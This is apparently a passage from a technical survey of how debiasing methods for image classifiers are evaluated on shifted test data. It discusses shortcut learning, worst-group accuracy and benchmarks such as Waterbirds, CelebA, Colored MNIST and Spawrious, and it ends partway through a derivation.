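# Out-of-distribution evaluation of bias mitigation in image classifiers

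## What is being tested when a debiased classifier meets shifted data?

An image classifier is a program that assigns a label to a picture, such as a species to a photograph of an animal or a diagnosis to an X-ray. Engineers train a neural network to do this by adjusting its parameters until its outputs match the labels on a large set of images. The trained classifier may depend on something other than the object in the picture, such as the scenery behind it. Debiasing methods, also called bias mitigation, change the data, the training procedure or the loss (the numerical penalty for a wrong answer) to reduce that dependence. To find out whether a method has worked, researchers test the classifier on images in which the scenery no longer goes with the label in the usual way.

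Any such test involves two distributions. A distribution here is a source of images, together with how often each kind of image comes from it. Images are in-distribution (ID) when they come from the same distribution as the training data, which researchers usually arrange by shuffling one collection and holding part of it back. They are out-of-distribution (OOD) when they come from a different one, either because someone built the test set to differ or because the pictures come from another place, period or camera. The baseline for every debiasing method is empirical risk minimisation (ERM), which is ordinary training. Given $n$ images $x_i$ with labels $y_i$, ERM looks for the parameters $\theta$ of the classifier $f_\theta$ that give the lowest average loss $\ell$:

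$$\hat\theta = \arg\min_\theta \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i), y_i\big)$$

Nothing in the formula specifies which part of an image ought to matter.

### Birds, backgrounds and shortcuts

In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built the Waterbirds dataset by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto new backgrounds. The classifier has to tell waterbirds (gulls, pelicans, mallards) from landbirds. In the training set, 95% of the waterbirds have water behind them and 95% of the landbirds have land. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. A network can classify most of these images correctly using either the bird or the background, and one trained with empirical risk minimization (ERM) tends to rely on whichever is easier to learn, as Ye, Zheng and colleagues note in *Spurious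 Correlations in Machine Learning* (2024).

The link between background and label is a spurious correlation, meaning that it holds in the training data but may not hold elsewhere. A classifier that relies on it is using a shortcut. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) define shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under more demanding conditions. In a toy experiment, they trained a small network to tell stars from moons. In the training images, stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new images with the same arrangement, but its accuracy fell to chance when position no longer indicated the label.

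At least three rules fit those training images. A network could classify by shape, by the number of white pixels (moons are smaller than stars), or by position. All three rules also work on ID test images, so an ID test cannot show which one the network has learned, however many images it contains. Randomising the size of the objects would show whether the network counts pixels, and moving them would show whether it relies on position. Geirhos and colleagues group decision rules by the tests they pass. Some rules fail on the training images. Others fit the training images but fail on new ID images, which is overfitting. Shortcuts work on both sets but fail on OOD images, where the intended rule still works.

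The same thing happens with real photographs and scans. Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018), in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, collected wildlife images from twenty camera traps and found that recognition generalised poorly to locations absent from training, especially for classifiers. Their paper is also the source of the often-repeated example of a network that recognises a cow on grass but misses it on a beach. Geirhos and colleagues describe a pneumonia detector that did well on scans from some hospitals but surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to identify the hospital, for example from a metal token visible on the scan, and relied heavily on that hospital's pneumonia rate to make its predictions.

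Researchers disagree about which correlations count as spurious. Ye and colleagues define a spurious cue as an attribute that is non-predictive of the label. In *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), Steinmann, Divo and colleagues object that a cue can agree with the label in every training image and still be spurious. They define a cue as spurious if it is irrelevant to the intended task, so the water behind a gull becomes a legitimate cue if the task is to classify by habitat. They also separate correlations that exist in the world (waterbirds do live near water) from those that come from sampling, such as a photographer's signature that appears only on the waterbird pictures. *Change is Hard* (2023), a study of shifts in the make-up of datasets, uses a more operational definition, in which a spurious correlation is present in the training data and absent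 from the test data. This definition is the easiest to apply, but it makes any verdict on a classifier depend on the choice of test set.

The terminology also varies. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) treats several research traditions as work on one problem. Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to understand human language but was watching the questioner's face.

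### Two meanings of "bias"

"Bias" is a worse source of confusion, because it can mean reliance on an incidental cue or unequal treatment of people. Li, Khayatkhoei and colleagues (2025), in *A Critical Review of Predominant Bias in Neural Networks*, went through 415 papers and found that many mix up two properties, some citing one as their motivation while addressing the other. Write $Y$ for the true label, $\hat Y$ for the prediction and $A$ for an attribute such as background or sex. In the first kind of bias, some measure of performance, such as accuracy or the rate of missed cases, differs between values of $A$. In the second, the predictions themselves depend on $A$:

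$$P(\hat Y \mid A=a) \neq P(\hat Y \mid A=a')$$

Reliance on a shortcut belongs with the second kind, but the inequality in the definition is informative about reliance only where attribute and label are independent. On data where most waterbirds are on water, even a perfect bird classifier will predict "waterbird" more often for images with water. This is one reason to want a balanced test set.

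Reliance on a cue becomes a matter of fairness when the cue is a protected attribute, meaning a socially salient category, such as race or sex, that has been a basis for unjustified adverse treatment. *Fairness and Bias Mitigation in Computer Vision* (Dehdashtian, He and colleagues, 2024) surveys both irrelevant backgrounds and demographic attributes, which pose similar technical problems. Sagawa and colleagues trained a network to recognise blond hair in CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs in which blond men are rare. In this case the cue is gender, and the errors fall on blond men.

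A classifier that labeled every woman "blond" and every man "dark" would be right for half the women and half the men on a test set with equal numbers of blond and dark-haired people of each sex. Its accuracy would be the same for both sexes, even though its predictions depended entirely on sex. The harm would show only in a finer measure, such as the share of blond people it identifies within each sex, which would be 100% for women and 0% for men.

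Unequal performance can also arise without a shortcut, in which case a debiasing method that removes shortcuts has nothing to remove. In *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023) found cases in medical imaging where shortcuts were not responsible for the unfairness. Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) report a similar result outside imaging in *WILDS*, a collection of datasets with shifts from real applications. In data on New York police stops, disparities between racial groups persisted even when they trained models specifically on the groups with the worst performance. They suspect that the data for those groups is noisier.

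### Groups, averages and gaps

Measuring reliance starts by sorting the images into groups. A group $g=(y,a)$ contains all images with label $y$ and cue value $a$, so the bird example has four: waterbirds on water, waterbirds on land, landbirds on land and landbirds on water. If $P_g$ is the distribution of images within group $g$ and $\alpha_g$ its share of the data, the training distribution is the mixture $P_{\text{train}}=\sum_g \alpha_g P_g$. Average accuracy is then a weighted sum of the accuracies in each group:

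$$\text{Acc}_\alpha(f)=\sum_g \alpha_g\,\text{Acc}_g(f), \qquad \sum_g \alpha_g = 1$$

Small groups almost vanish from this sum. *Mind the GAP* (2024) gives the CelebA shares as 44% non-blond women, 14% blond women, 41% non-blond men and 1% blond men. A classifier that got every blond man wrong would lose about one point of average accuracy. For this reason researchers also report worst-group accuracy:

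$$\text{Acc}_{\text{worst}}(f)=\min_g\,\text{Acc}_g(f)$$

Average and worst-group accuracy can differ widely. With ordinary training, Sagawa and colleagues measured 97.3% average and 60.0% worst-group accuracy for bird classification, and 94.8% and 41.1% for hair colour.

Average accuracies from different papers may not be comparable, because the same classifier can get quite different averages depending on how the groups are weighted. The Waterbirds test set has each kind of bird equally often on land and on water, but Sagawa and colleagues weight the group accuracies by each group's share of the training data when they report an average. Their 97.3% is therefore an in-distribution figure, even though the test set is not in-distribution. *An Investigation of Critical Issues in Bias Mitigation Techniques* (2021) instead weights all groups equally and calls the result unbiased accuracy.

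The last measure is the ID–OOD gap, the accuracy that one model loses between the two kinds of test:

$$\text{Gap}(f)=\text{Acc}_{\text{ID}}(f)-\text{Acc}_{\text{OOD}}(f)$$

### Two classifiers, three tests

In a simplified version of the bird task, the background matches the label in 95% of training images. *Improving Evaluation of Debiasing in Image Classification* (2022) calls images that follow this pattern bias-aligned (a waterbird on water) and those that break it bias-conflicting (a waterbird on land). Classifier A uses only the background, so it gets every bias-aligned image right and every bias-conflicting image wrong. Classifier B uses only the bird and is right 90% of the time in every group.

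A classifier's accuracy on a test is $rp+(1-r)q$, where $p$ is its accuracy on bias-aligned images, $q$ is its accuracy on bias-conflicting images, and $r$ is the share of test images that are bias-aligned. An ordinary in-distribution test has $r=0.95$, a balanced test has $r=0.5$, and a reversed test, in which most waterbirds stand on land, has $r=0.05$. The table also includes a classifier C, which performs close to chance.

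| Classifier | Bias-aligned | Bias-conflicting | Ordinary test | Balanced test | Reversed test | Gap, ordinary to balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 0% | 95% | 50% | 5% | 45 points |
| B (bird only) | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0 points |
| C (near guessing) | 55% | 45% | 54.5% | 50% | 45.5% | 4.5 points |

Classifier A, which has learned nothing about birds, beats classifier B by five points on the in-distribution (ID) test, so anyone choosing by ID accuracy would deploy A. A stays ahead as long as more than 90% of the test images are bias-aligned. As the share falls below 90%, B wins by a steadily growing margin. Worst-group accuracy clearly separates the two, at 0% for A and 90% for B.

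Classifier C shows why the gap alone is poor evidence. Suppose a debiasing method turned A into C. The gap would shrink from 45 points to 4.5, which looks like a success, but only because ID accuracy fell by 40.5 points. Accuracy on the balanced test would still be 50%. The reversed test would be even more misleading, since accuracy would rise from 5% to 45.5% just because random guessing beats a rule that is nearly always wrong. Readers need the accuracies to see what happened, and Koh and colleagues ask developers to report both ID and OOD figures.

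When the gap between ID and OOD accuracy narrows in real results, it is usually because OOD accuracy has risen and ID accuracy has fallen. Sagawa and colleagues trained a bird classifier to minimise the loss of its worst group and stopped the training early. Its average accuracy was 93.2% and its worst-group accuracy 86.0%, against 97.3% and 60.0% for ordinary training. If the average counts as the ID figure and the worst group as the OOD figure, a convention that Koh and colleagues use for some of their datasets, the gap narrowed by 30.1 points. Most of that, 26.0 points, came from better performance on the worst group, and the other 4.1 came from a lower average.

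A gap can also mislead because the shifted images are simply harder. Koh and colleagues give the example of a program that finds wheat heads in photographs of fields, with training images from Europe and test images from North America. Densely packed wheat is harder to detect, so if the test fields were denser, accuracy would drop even for a model with local training data. Let $f_{\text{train}}$ be the model trained on the original distribution and $f_{\text{test}}$ a comparable model trained on the shifted one. The gap then splits in two:

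$$\underbrace{\text{Acc}_{\text{ID}}(f_{\text{train}})-\text{Acc}_{\text{OOD}}(f_{\text{test}})}_{\text{difference in difficulty}}+\underbrace{\text{Acc}_{\text{OOD}}(f_{\text{test}})-\text{Acc}_{\text{OOD}}(f_{\text{train}})}_{\text{cost of the shift}}$$

Only the second term measures the effect of the shift. Koh and colleagues seldom had enough labelled data from the shifted distribution to train on it alone, so they approximated $f_{\text{test}}$ with a model trained on a mixture of data from the original and shifted distributions. On the wheat images, this model reached 63.3%, against 49.6% for the model trained without North American data. Both models were tested on the shifted distribution, so the 13.7-point gap is hard to attribute to difficult fields.

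### Less reliance and better generalisation

Papers on debiasing tend to claim both that a classifier relies less on a cue and that it generalises better. In the bird example, reliance on the background is the difference $p-q$, and accuracy on the balanced test is the mean $(p+q)/2$. The gap between the ordinary and the balanced test is $0.45(p-q)$, so it depends only on reliance, not on balanced accuracy. Going from A to C cuts reliance from 100 points to 10 with no gain in balanced accuracy. Conversely, a network that improves from 92% to 99% on bias-aligned images and from 60% to 67% on bias-conflicting ones generalises better by seven points with no change in its reliance on the background.

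*Distributionally Robust Optimization with Probabilistic Group* (2023) takes high worst-group accuracy as a sign both that a model generalises to groups where the correlation fails and that it relies less on the cue. The first conclusion is true almost by definition for those groups. The second is an inference that does not always hold. In the network that went from 60% to 67%, worst-group accuracy rose but reliance on the cue did not change.

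Even the first reading covers only one kind of shift, because the formulas above let the groups' shares change but keep the images within each group the same. In deployment, those images may change too. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) tested changes within the minority group. In Waterbirds, it changed the mix of species but not the relation between birds and backgrounds that the tested methods are meant to handle. Most of the existing methods in the comparison lost a notable amount of worst-group accuracy. One of them, PDE, had scored slightly higher than the paper's own method on the original test, but its performance fell by about 34.7% after the change.

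A method that helps with one kind of shift can even hurt with another. Koh and colleagues cite earlier work in which models were robust to corrupted images but not to a change of dataset. They also cite a method that improved robustness on a standard vision dataset but consistently reduced it on satellite images.

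## How are shifted test sets built, and what can each kind show?

To test whether a classifier relies on a cue, researchers have to break the link between the cue and the label, and most ways of doing so also change other things about the images. The more these other things change, the harder it is to tell why accuracy fell. Bahng, Chun and colleagues (2020), in *Learning De-biased Representations with Biased Representations*, separate two kinds of shift. In a cross-bias shift, the cue takes the same values as in training but goes with different labels. For example, a classifier that was trained on frogs only in swamps and birds only in the sky is tested on a bird in a swamp. In a cross-domain shift, the cue itself takes new values, as when a classifier trained on animals in the wild is tested on animals indoors. Commonly used test sets are built in five ways.

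| Construction | Example | Is the cue familiar from training? | Is its pairing with the label familiar? | What else can lower accuracy? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New proportions of the same groups | Half of all waterbirds on land, up from 5% | Yes | Yes | Few training images in some groups, wrong labels |
| Reversed correlation | Digits that mostly swap their usual colours | Yes | Yes, but rare | Wrong labels |
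| Edited images | A fish on a background from an insect photograph | Mostly | Often not | Traces of cutting and pasting |
| New pairings or new cue values | A breed of dog on snow for the first time | Sometimes | No | Unfamiliar scenery |
| Independent collection | Photographs from cameras in new places | Partly | Partly | Style, lighting, viewpoint, mix of classes |

### New proportions: Waterbirds and CelebA

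Sagawa and colleagues made Waterbirds by placing birds from CUB onto backgrounds from Places, a collection of scenes. CUB contains 11,788 photographs of 200 species, with an outline of each bird. The water backgrounds are oceans and natural lakes, and the land backgrounds are bamboo and broadleaf forests. The validation set, which researchers use to choose their settings, has the same even split between land and water backgrounds as the test set. Sagawa and colleagues point out that a normal application would not offer such a validation set.

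Their hair-colour task used CelebA photos without any pasting, along with the dataset's own "blond" and "male" labels and official split. That split has 1,387 blond men among 162,770 training images. They could not create more images of blond men, so the CelebA test set is as imbalanced as the training set.

Every group in these test sets also occurs in training. If the training data come from $\sum_g \alpha_g P_g$, the balanced Waterbirds test data come from

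$$P_{\text{test}}=\sum_g q_g P_g, \qquad \alpha_g > 0 \text{ for every } g,$$

with the same $P_g$ and new weights $q_g$. Waterbirds on land make up 1.2% of the training images and about 11% of the test images. Waterbirds is therefore not OOD in the strict sense, in which the test data contain something that never occurs in training. A researcher who knows the groups can weight each training image by $q_g/\alpha_g$ and so train, in effect, on the test distribution. The difficulty is that 56 images then have to represent a whole group.

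The Waterbirds test set contains no new kinds of bird or scenery, so these cannot explain a drop in accuracy. The cleanest comparison is between waterbirds on water and waterbirds on land, because the dataset's builders chose which birds to put on each background, and little else should differ. Comparing waterbirds with landbirds is less clean because waterbirds are also the rarer class. In CelebA, nobody controlled which hair went with which gender, so blond men may also differ from blond women in the length or shade of their hair. That could explain part of the low accuracy on blond men.

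Wrong labels are a more awkward problem. In *MaskTune*, Asgari Taghanaki, Khani and colleagues (2022) found landbirds labelled as waterbirds and backgrounds that already contained birds, and they released a corrected version of the dataset. *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) traces label errors to the original script, which searched for waterbird names anywhere in a species' name and so found "Tern" in "Western Meadowlark" and "Western Wood-Pewee". "Eastern Towhee" also contains "tern". The class list in *Diagnosing and Mitigating Evidence Misgrounding in Multimodal Knowledge Editing* (2026) still includes all three species as waterbirds.

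Matching whole words lowers the share of waterbirds from about 23% to 21.1%, so more than one in twenty of the "waterbirds" are landbirds. A classifier that judged every bird correctly would therefore lose several points of accuracy on waterbirds, unless it had learned the exceptions from the training labels. *Spawrious* (Lynch, Dovonon et al., 2023) suggests that Waterbirds is close to saturated, since one method reaches 90.5% worst-group accuracy, but some of the remaining error may come from the labels. CUB also has labeling errors, and *Facing the Hard Problems in FGVC* (2020) describes a corrected version, CUB++. However, labeling one species of gull as another doesn't matter when the task is only to tell waterbirds from landbirds.

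The birds in Waterbirds also look pasted onto their backgrounds. A network trained on such composites sees the same traces of editing in training and testing, so they can hardly explain a drop in accuracy. They may matter more for a model that never trained on composites, and *SpurLens* (2025) warns that language models with image input may fail on Waterbirds because the pictures look artificial. Some CUB photographs are also in ImageNet, the large collection of labelled web images on which most researchers pretrain their networks, so a network may have seen a test bird during pretraining. That would tend to raise accuracy on both backgrounds and make the birds seem easier to classify than they are.

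In *Consistency and Accuracy of CelebA Attribute Values*, Wu, Bezold and colleagues (2022) asked two people to label 1,000 CelebA photographs independently. The two disagreed about blond hair in 101 cases and about sex in 23. Among 5,068 pairs of duplicate photographs in the collection, 112 had contradictory labels for blond hair. Wu and colleagues also checked 500 images labelled "male" and judged 4.2% of those labels wrong.

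Even that error rate may matter for blond men, because they are so rare. If the women mislabelled as men are blond as often as other women, the group shares in the previous section imply that roughly 0.4% of all images are blond women labelled as blond men, while the whole "blond men" group is only 0.85% of the training set. The 0.4% estimate is crude, and Wu and colleagues did not audit this group. They published corrected labels for only one attribute, whether the mouth is slightly open. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* resamples CelebA to control the size of each group, which sets the strength of the correlation but does not correct the labels.

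### A reversed correlation: Colored MNIST

*Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019) introduced Colored MNIST, which is built from a standard collection of grey handwritten digits. The digits 0 to 4 get the label 0, and 5 to 9 get the label 1. A quarter of the labels, chosen at random, are then flipped. Each image is coloured red if its final label is 1 and green if it is 0, but the colours are swapped with probability $p_e$. This probability is 0.1 in one training environment, 0.2 in the other and 0.9 in the test environment. Salaudeen and Koyejo (2022), in *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI)*, call the three environments +90%, +80% and −90%. The version in *Invariant Risk Minimization Games* (2020) has 30,000 images in each training environment and 10,000 in the test environment.

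These numbers fix what each simple rule will score:

| Rule | +90% | +80% | −90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the colour | 90% | 80% | 10% |
| Follow the shape of the digit | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Follow the opposite of the colour | 10% | 20% | 90% |

Across the two training environments combined, colour predicts the label correctly 85% of the time and shape only 75%, so ordinary training (ERM) learns to use colour. In *Invariant Risk Minimization*, an ERM network reached 87.4% accuracy on the training environments but 17.1% on the test environment, while a network given greyscale digits reached 73.0% on the test environment. No rule can exceed 85% on new images from the training mixture, so the 87.4% also implies that the network memorised a little of its training data.

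The digits and colours are the same kinds throughout, so the only plausible explanation for a score far below 50% is that the network follows the colour. A classifier that uses only shape cannot be expected to exceed 75%, so one that scores 85% on the −90% environment must also be using colour, but in reverse, perhaps because someone tuned it on the test data.

Colored MNIST is the same kind of test as Waterbirds, but harsher. Both colours occur with both labels in training, and the test changes only how often. But in Colored MNIST, colour predicts the training labels better than digit shape does, whereas in Waterbirds a perfect bird classifier would beat one that relied on the background. Any method that succeeds on Colored MNIST's −90% environment therefore has to give up in-distribution accuracy.

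Averages over the three environments can hide a model's reliance on colour. Salaudeen and Koyejo held out each environment in turn and trained on the other two. ERM scored 71.8% on +90%, 72.8% on +80% and 10.0% on −90%, for a mean of 51.5%. Only the −90% score tests reliance on colour. For the other two scores, the training data included −90%, so colour agreed with the label in about half the training images and was useless as a shortcut.

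"Biased MNIST" refers to more than one dataset, so scores from different papers are comparable only if the papers use the same version. In the version from Bahng and colleagues, the background colour correlates with the digit. *An Investigation of Critical Issues in Bias Mitigation Techniques* uses the name for a harder set in which several cues, including the digit's position and the background texture, correlate with the label. Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues use it for a third version, whose training set has a small blue square in the corner of 99% of the digits 0 to 4 and 1% of the digits 5 to 9. In their biased test set, every digit from 5 to 9 has the square and no other digit does.

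### Edited photographs: ImageNet-9

Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020), in *Noise or Signal*, built ImageNet-9 by sorting ImageNet photographs into nine broad classes (dog, bird, vehicle, reptile, carnivore, insect, instrument, primate and fish), with 5,045 training and 450 test images in each. The correlations between background and class are those already present in ImageNet, not set to a chosen strength. Networks trained on backgrounds alone classified 40–50% of the test images correctly, compared with 11% for guessing. Some of that accuracy comes from the shape of the area where the object was removed. A network trained only on objects still scored about 23% on the background-only images, apparently by using the object's size.

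To vary the background, Xiao and colleagues cut out objects with GrabCut and pasted them onto other images. In Mixed-Same, the new background comes from another image of the same class. In Mixed-Rand, it comes from an image of a random class. Objects in both sets have rough edges and may retain bits of their old background, so the difference in accuracy between the sets, called the BG-gap, leaves out the damage done by pasting. The table gives their accuracies for ResNet-50 trained either on all of ImageNet or only on its images of the nine classes. The last two columns are calculated from the others.

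| Training data | Original | Mixed-Same | Mixed-Rand | Lost by pasting | BG-gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of ImageNet | 96.2% | 82.3% | 76.3% | 13.9 points | 6.0 points |
| Nine classes only | 96.3% | 89.9% | 75.6% | 6.4 points | 14.3 points |

Both networks lose about 20 points of accuracy between the original photographs and Mixed-Rand. The network trained on all of ImageNet loses most of those points before the background changes class, whereas the other network loses most of them afterwards. Comparing only the original photographs with Mixed-Rand would therefore wrongly suggest that the two networks depend on backgrounds about equally. Xiao and colleagues could not fully explain why the ImageNet network relies less on backgrounds. Training with more detailed classes reduced this reliance slightly, and training on more data hardly reduced it.

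Even the BG-gap slightly underestimates the effect of a misleading background if the random choice can include the object's own class. One Mixed-Rand background in nine then still matches the object, so a mismatch lowers accuracy by $9/8$ of the gap, or about 16 points for the network trained on nine classes.

ImageNet's labels are another source of error. *Bugs in the Data* (2022) reports that 12.3% of ImageNet's wildlife images have the wrong label, from 7% for birds to 27% for reptiles. Using the nine broad classes probably removes many of these mistakes, because a snake labelled as another kind of snake is still a reptile. Errors between classes remain, such as a wild carnivore labelled as a dog.

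Recent work makes the editing more careful. *Peel, Don't Whack* rebuilds Waterbirds with a watermark as a second cue and changes one thing at a time in each picture. Its edits include swapping the background, swapping the bird while keeping the background, and harmless changes such as a mirror image or a slight change of colour. If a harmless edit moves the prediction as much as a new background does, the background is not to blame. Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, also work with pairs of pictures that share a foreground. For a cue $q$ and the class $c$ that the network predicts, they measure

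$$\Delta_q(x)=z_c(x)-z_c(x^{\setminus q}),$$

where $z_c$ is the network's score for the class and $x^{\setminus q}$ is the same picture without the cue. A positive value means that the cue supported the prediction, even if the predicted class stays the same. Accuracy would miss such cases.

### New pairings and new backgrounds: Spawrious

Text-to-image programs can generate whole images, which makes cutting and pasting unnecessary. Lynch and colleagues used one, Stable Diffusion, to make the 152,064 images of Spawrious, which show four breeds of dog (bulldog, dachshund, labrador and corgi) on six backgrounds (beach, desert, dirt, jungle, mountain and snow). They then ran a captioning program on each image and discarded those whose captions lacked key words such as "dog". This check catches an empty landscape but may miss a labrador that looks like another breed.

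In the one-to-one version, each breed appears on its own background in 97% of its images in one training environment and 87% in the other. The remaining images of all four breeds share a common background. At test time, every breed appears on a background it never had in training. In the easy version, for example, bulldogs are mostly in the desert and corgis in the snow during training, while in the test bulldogs are on dirt and corgis are in the jungle.

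The many-to-many version links pairs of breeds to pairs of backgrounds. In its easy form, the training images show bulldogs and dachshunds on dirt and in the jungle, and labradors and corgis on snow and on the beach. The test set swaps the two pairs of backgrounds. A classifier that used only the background would get every test image wrong in both the one-to-one and many-to-many versions. On the training data, it would get about 94% right in the one-to-one version but 50% in the many-to-many version, because dirt, for example, rules out labradors and corgis but doesn't distinguish bulldogs from dachshunds.

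Nearly all the backgrounds in the Spawrious tests also appear in training, although Lynch and colleagues describe the test domains as unseen. In the easy one-to-one version, for example, bulldogs on dirt are new, but the training images include labradors on dirt. The exception is snow in the medium one-to-one version, which appears in none of that version's training images. Spawrious is therefore mostly a cross-bias test in the sense of Bahng and colleagues. It still goes further than Waterbirds because its test pairings never appear in training, so no reweighting can recover them.

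Accuracy may drop on Spawrious because the background points to the wrong breed, or because the network fails on a combination of breed and background it has never seen. Stable Diffusion may also draw some breeds less well on some backgrounds. The difficulty levels call for caution too, because Lynch and colleagues chose the splits by how badly an ordinarily trained classifier did on them and offer no theory of why the hard ones are hard.

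### Separating a misleading background from a new one

*When Do Deep Ensembles Improve Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (Hidayat, 2026), a bachelor's thesis from Delft, separates these causes with two tests. Its images are black silhouettes of handwritten digits on small colour photographs. In training, each digit class has its own $N$ photographs, so the background alone identifies the digit. One test reshuffles these photographs across digits, so a 3 may appear on a background that was always paired with a 7. The other uses photographs that did not appear in training.

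The reshuffled test permits a more direct measure than accuracy. Let $y_{\text{bg}}$ be the digit to which the background belonged in training. Hidayat's background-follow rate is the share of test images for which the network answers with that digit:

$$\text{BFR}=P(\hat Y = y_{\text{bg}})$$

With eight photographs per digit, a small network got 71.3% of the reshuffled images right and had a background-follow rate of 26.9%. It was wrong on 28.7% of the images, so in nearly all its mistakes it predicted the digit that went with the background. If its mistakes had been spread evenly over the nine wrong digits, the background-follow rate would have been about 3%.

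Unseen photographs cannot show this, because they were not paired with any digit in training. With four photographs per digit, the same kind of network scored 45.7% on unseen backgrounds and 37.5% on reshuffled ones. A network trained on the digits alone reached about 94%, so the digits themselves were not hard to recognize. The low score on unseen backgrounds combines the effects of losing a helpful cue and of encountering unfamiliar scenery, and accuracy alone cannot separate them. The reshuffled backgrounds, which were familiar but misleading, lowered accuracy more than the unseen ones, though the comparison is not exact because the two tests use different photographs.

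The number of photographs also mattered, although the correlation was perfect throughout. With 32 photographs per digit, accuracy on the reshuffled test exceeded 91%, presumably because the backgrounds had become harder to memorise than the digits. The strength of a correlation, such as the 95% in Waterbirds, therefore does not alone determine how likely a network is to use a shortcut. Hidayat cautions that a network may use the background without predicting $y_{\text{bg}}$, which the rate would miss.

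### Independently collected images

The remaining test sets use separately collected pictures, so no one controls how they differ from the training images. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues made ImageNet-A by collecting photographs of 200 ImageNet classes and keeping about 7,500 that a ResNet-50 misclassified. That network scores close to zero by construction, and networks that make similar mistakes are also at a disadvantage. A low score doesn't identify the cause of the errors, which may be a misleading background, an odd angle or a very small object.

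ImageNet-R has 30,000 paintings, cartoons, toys and other renditions of 200 ImageNet classes. ImageNet-Sketch, by Haohan Wang and colleagues, has about 50 black-and-white drawings for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes. A sketch removes colour, texture and most of the background, and it also changes the object's outline. A drop in accuracy could come from reliance on any of the missing cues or from the unfamiliar style. For models trained on huge web collections, the style may already be familiar, since the web has many cartoons and sketches.

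Camera traps come closer to a real application. Beery and colleagues, whose dataset is usually called Terra Incognita, trained a classifier on photographs from ten of their twenty locations, then tested it at the same locations on other days and at nine new ones. On whole images, its error rose from about 19% at the old locations to 41% at the new ones. When they cropped each picture to the animal, the error still rose from about 8% to 20%. Cropping removes most of the scenery, so a different background cannot easily account for the whole increase. Cameras also differ in height, lighting and distance from the animals, and the mix of species changes from place to place.

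WILDS contains a larger set of this kind, with 203,029 images from 323 camera traps in its current version. Images from 48 of those traps are used only for the OOD test. Lynch and colleagues object that WILDS and similar collections do not include an explicit correlation between surroundings and label that is reversed in the test. In the satellite images of WILDS, for example, the mix of labels differs between Africa and other regions, but the test images differ from the training images mainly in being several years newer. This limits WILDS as a test for shortcuts, but it matters less if the aim is to find out how a classifier will do in a new place, where the causes occur together anyway. Koh and colleagues' check for harder images can measure the effect of one of those causes, but it cannot identify the cue.

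### Whether the test sets agree

*Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun, 2024) compared published results for 22 debiasing methods and found that these test sets rank them in substantially different orders. For example, the best method on Waterbirds was the second worst on NICO++, a collection of objects photographed in varied surroundings. This suggests that the sets don't all measure the same ability.

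Bell and colleagues ask three things of a test set. Ordinary training should do worse on some groups than on others, different methods should get different scores, and sets that pose a similar problem should rank methods similarly. To compare the problems, they train one network with ERM and another that gives small groups more weight. They then measure how much better the second explains the labels of the worst group:

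$$K=\log\frac{P(Y^{\text{WG}}\mid X^{\text{WG}},M_{\text{reweighted}})}{P(Y^{\text{WG}}\mid X^{\text{WG}},M_{\text{ERM}})}$$

A high $K$ means that the spurious cue accounts for much of the difficulty. $K$ is 2.39 for CelebA, 1.32 for Waterbirds and −0.47 for NICO++. It is also 1.32 for a copy of Waterbirds with urban and rural backgrounds. Waterbirds and CelebA do well on all three criteria, whereas a version of ImageNet-9 fails all of them. With ordinary training, the group accuracies on this version of ImageNet-9 have a standard deviation of only 0.65 points, compared with 12.65 for Waterbirds. That result is a reason not to score ImageNet-9 by its worst group, but it does not affect the comparison of Mixed-Same with Mixed-Rand, which needs no groups.

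Using $K$ this way is somewhat circular. It measures how much reweighting helps, and many debiasing methods are forms of reweighting, so test sets with a similar $K$ may agree partly because the same family of methods does well on them. Bell and colleagues got almost identical results when they replaced simple reweighting with group DRO, the worst-group training of Sagawa and colleagues, but that method also gives more weight to groups with high loss. The circularity doesn't undermine the practical advice of Bell and colleagues, which is to choose a method by its results on the test set whose $K$ is closest to that of one's own data, instead of averaging over sets that disagree.

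## How do debiasing methods work, and what do they assume about the shift?

In Waterbirds, unlike in Colored MNIST, the true feature predicts the training labels better than the cue (the background) does, yet classifiers trained the ordinary way (ERM) still rely on the cue. To find out why, Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization*, studied tasks in which the true feature predicts the label perfectly and even a linear classifier can use it. They traced this reliance on the cue to two properties of the training data, a statistical skew and a geometric skew. Debiasing methods differ in which skew they remove and in what someone has to know about the images beforehand.

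### Why ordinary training takes the shortcut

Let $y=1$ for a waterbird and $y=-1$ for a landbird. A linear classifier takes two numbers as inputs: $x_{\text{bird}}$, which always equals $y$, and $x_{\text{bg}}$, which equals $y$ in a share $p$ of the images and $-y$ in the rest. It predicts "waterbird" if the score $s=w_{\text{bird}}x_{\text{bird}}+w_{\text{bg}}x_{\text{bg}}$ is positive. Gradient descent, the usual training procedure, repeatedly changes the weights in the direction that lowers the loss, here $e^{-ys}$, fastest.

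At the start, both weights are zero and every image has equal influence on the update. The first step raises $w_{\text{bird}}$ in proportion to 1 and $w_{\text{bg}}$ in proportion to $p-(1-p)=2p-1$, which is 0.9 when $p=0.95$. The background gains almost as much weight as the bird simply because bias-aligned images are so numerous, an effect called statistical skew.

Later steps correct the imbalance, but slowly. If the steps are very small, the weights at time $t$ satisfy

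$$w_{\text{bird}}+w_{\text{bg}}=\ln(1+2pt), \qquad w_{\text{bird}}-w_{\text{bg}}=\ln\big(1+2(1-p)t\big).$$

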